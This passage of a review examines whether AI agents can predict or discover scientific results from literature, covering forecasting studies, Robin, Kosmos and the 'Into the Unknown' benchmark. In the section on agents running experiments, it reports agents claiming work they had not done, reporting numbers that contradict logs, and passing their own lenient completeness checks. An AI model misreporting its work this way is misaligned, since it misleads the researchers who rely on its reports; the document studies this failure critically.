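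The rise from 42 to 53 percent in Wen and colleagues' test is real, but some of it may reflect steadier answers instead of better judgement. They showed the model each pair in both orders and marked it wrong if its choice changed. A model that picked at random each time would therefore score 25 percent, and one that picked at random but kept the same choice when the order changed would score 50.

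Extra training improved accuracy far more than retrieval did. Training on the results of thousands of earlier experiments raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52 to 77 percent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that training on past results let smaller models match or beat frontier models.

Documents can be useful for one question and worthless for another, which may explain why the two studies of events seem to conflict. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* suggests that web search helped with technology, health and culture because many of those questions were about whether an announced event, such as a drug approval, would happen on schedule. A regulator's page is directly relevant to such an approval. But every model did worse with retrieval in at least one subject.

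The leak-free documents in the other study left the odds almost unchanged. They may have been uninformative, or the model may have failed to use them. The model scored much better with leaked documents, so it could use a page that revealed the outcome.

Working longer did not improve scores on the laboratory tasks. GPT-6 Astra ran for a median of 4.8 times as long at maximum effort as at medium effort, and its average score was 0.022 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Tu and colleagues also detected no link between an agent's score and the number of web pages it fetched. In some runs they read closely, agents simulated a property that was easy to calculate but did not determine the result, or abandoned a good early ranking because of an unchecked assumption.

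Missing background knowledge explains only part of models' errors in forecasting scientific events. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), models given relevant earlier knowledge forecast later events better but still made large errors.

### From literature to hypothesis in Robin and Kosmos

Some systems use what they read to propose experiments. Robin, from FutureHouse, combines agents that search the literature with one that analyses laboratory data. According to *Robin* (2025), its developers asked it for new treatments for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease. It proposed using a class of drugs called ROCK inhibitors to help the cells that support the retina clear away debris. In laboratory tests of several compounds, the ROCK inhibitor ripasudil was the most effective at this.

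Robin's proposal resembles Swanson's. Researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, and Robin's developers say it was the first to propose them for the dry form based on their effect on debris clearance. Robin found the class of drug and a reason to try it in the literature. Tests showed which compound worked best in cells, but only a clinical trial could show whether it protects patients' sight.

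*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives the system a dataset and a broad goal. It works for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers, runs its own analyses and writes several reports in which every statement cites a paper or code.

Outside scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports without seeing the supporting code or papers. The paper gives only percentages for each type of statement, but only one set of counts matches all of them.

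| Type of statement | Accurate | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5 |
| Statements from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1 |
| Synthesis of analysis and literature | 11 of 19 | 57.9 |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4 |

The 57.9 percent figure is based on only 19 synthesis statements, so its margin of error is about 22 points. Chance could explain the gap between synthesis and literature statements, but it would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between synthesis and the other two types combined. The developers also chose the three reports, which they call representative. The result is early evidence from one 2025 system, though it fits the evaluators' comment that Kosmos tends to make overly strong claims.

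In one analysis, for example, Kosmos examined chemicals in the brains of mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. It matched the original team's finding that the brain seemed to be recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, but it also concluded that the brain was not making new ones. The dataset recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and either recycling or new production could have led to the same amounts. Mitchener and colleagues say that settling this untested question would take measurements over time, so more analysis of the same data could not have answered it.

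### When agents run the experiments themselves

If the missing experiment needs only a computer, an agent could run it instead of predicting the result. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this well. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own papers. One idea was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method could tolerate before its results failed.

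Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, one for each idea. They had the original paper, its code and data, powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. The instructions listed every condition a paper had to meet, including conditions on integrity (for example, every number had to match the logs), completeness, and the scientist's own standard for success.

None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity. The text did not match the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work the agent had not done. *Beyond fabrication*, which found 53 unsupported numbers, studied these same papers.

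GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none. GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, which might have favoured its own papers. One missed condition was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra met 83.6 percent of the conditions on completeness and success, so zero complete successes does not mean that the work was worthless.

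Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. Claude then based its completeness check on the launch program's list rather than the plan, so the check reported that all 41 runs had finished even though four planned experiments never took place.

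For a given agent, longer runs were not associated with better papers. These agents could make new observations, so the equal-likelihood argument did not apply to them. They fell short in designing, finishing and honestly reporting their experiments.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

People who work on literature-based discovery argue that much published knowledge has gone unnoticed. Swanson's link, for example, was in print but went unnoticed until someone searched both fields. Writing for the OECD, four practitioners, including Smalheiser and Hahn-Powell, describe the prospects for generating new scientific knowledge from scattered datasets and publications. No specialist can read more than a small part of the literature, but an agent can read 1,500 papers in a day.

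Data can also hold overlooked findings. In measurements from ageing mouse brains, Kosmos found that a family of protective genes became less active in a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. The researchers who had collected the data had missed this, and they found the same pattern in another group's data. Kosmos's suggestion that the change makes the cells vulnerable remains a hypothesis.

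Tu and colleagues take the opposing view, arguing that calculation can usually narrow a list of candidates but "the answer still comes from the experiment." A chemist who wants to know which additive makes a zinc battery last longer has to build and test the batteries. On this view, agents that read faster will mostly produce more hypotheses than laboratories can test.

The value of reading depends on how well an agent can use it to rank the candidates. Suppose a laboratory has 100 candidate treatments, of which 10 work, and can run only 20 tests. If it chose at random, it would find two working treatments on average. If an agent's ranking put six of the 10 in its top 20, the laboratory would find six, though it would still need the tests to identify them. Better ranking matters most when tests take a lot of time or money. In the unpublished projects that Wen and colleagues used, researchers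 had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea.

Experiments also improve later predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and several universities, used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving models lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between their predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. These lessons could help more than switching models or reasoning for longer. Some also carried over to other settings, so a laboratory that published its records could help others choose their next test.

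The evidence suggests that most open questions about the physical world need new experiments to answer them. Reading helps mainly with choosing which experiment to run. The exceptions are questions whose answers already follow from established theory or from data that nobody has combined. A random sample of open questions could show how common these exceptions are, but the studies here did not use one.

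### What the report may claim

A report can be useful without claiming to answer the scooter question. At minimum, it can offer the hypothesis that slower cars may reduce scooter injuries by making collisions less severe. It should give the source for each step in that reasoning and state that one step, the share of injuries that cars cause, is untested.

Sometimes the documents also support a range of possible effects. Suppose hospital interviews show that 30 percent of injured scooter riders had collided with a car. If the limit affects only those collisions, never makes them worse and does not change how many people ride, it must prevent between 0 and 30 percent of scooter injuries. The effect could fall outside that range if an assumption is wrong. For example, injuries could rise if safer streets attracted many new riders.

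A probability needs a basis that the reader can inspect. For example, the agent might find 20 traffic measures that reduced road injuries overall, 14 of which also reduced injuries to cyclists. That would suggest a probability of about 70 percent for scooter riders, if scooters resemble bicycles in the ways that matter. With only 20 cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 48 to 85 percent. A bare statement of 70 percent confidence would be worth much less, because the models' confidence tracked their accuracy poorly in *SciPredict*.

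The report can also propose a test that would settle the question, and use the range to plan it. Researchers might want an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent fall, the middle of the range, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If there were *N* injuries before the limit, they would expect 0.85*N* over an equal period afterwards. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about √(1.85*N*). The expected fall, 0.15*N*, has to be about 2.8 times that, which gives an *N* of roughly 650.

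A city with 100 scooter injuries a year would need more than six years of records both before and after the change, so the researchers would have to combine data from several cities. They should include similar cities that kept the old limit, to account for changes in scooter use and traffic. They should also decide before collecting the data which result would count against the hypothesis.
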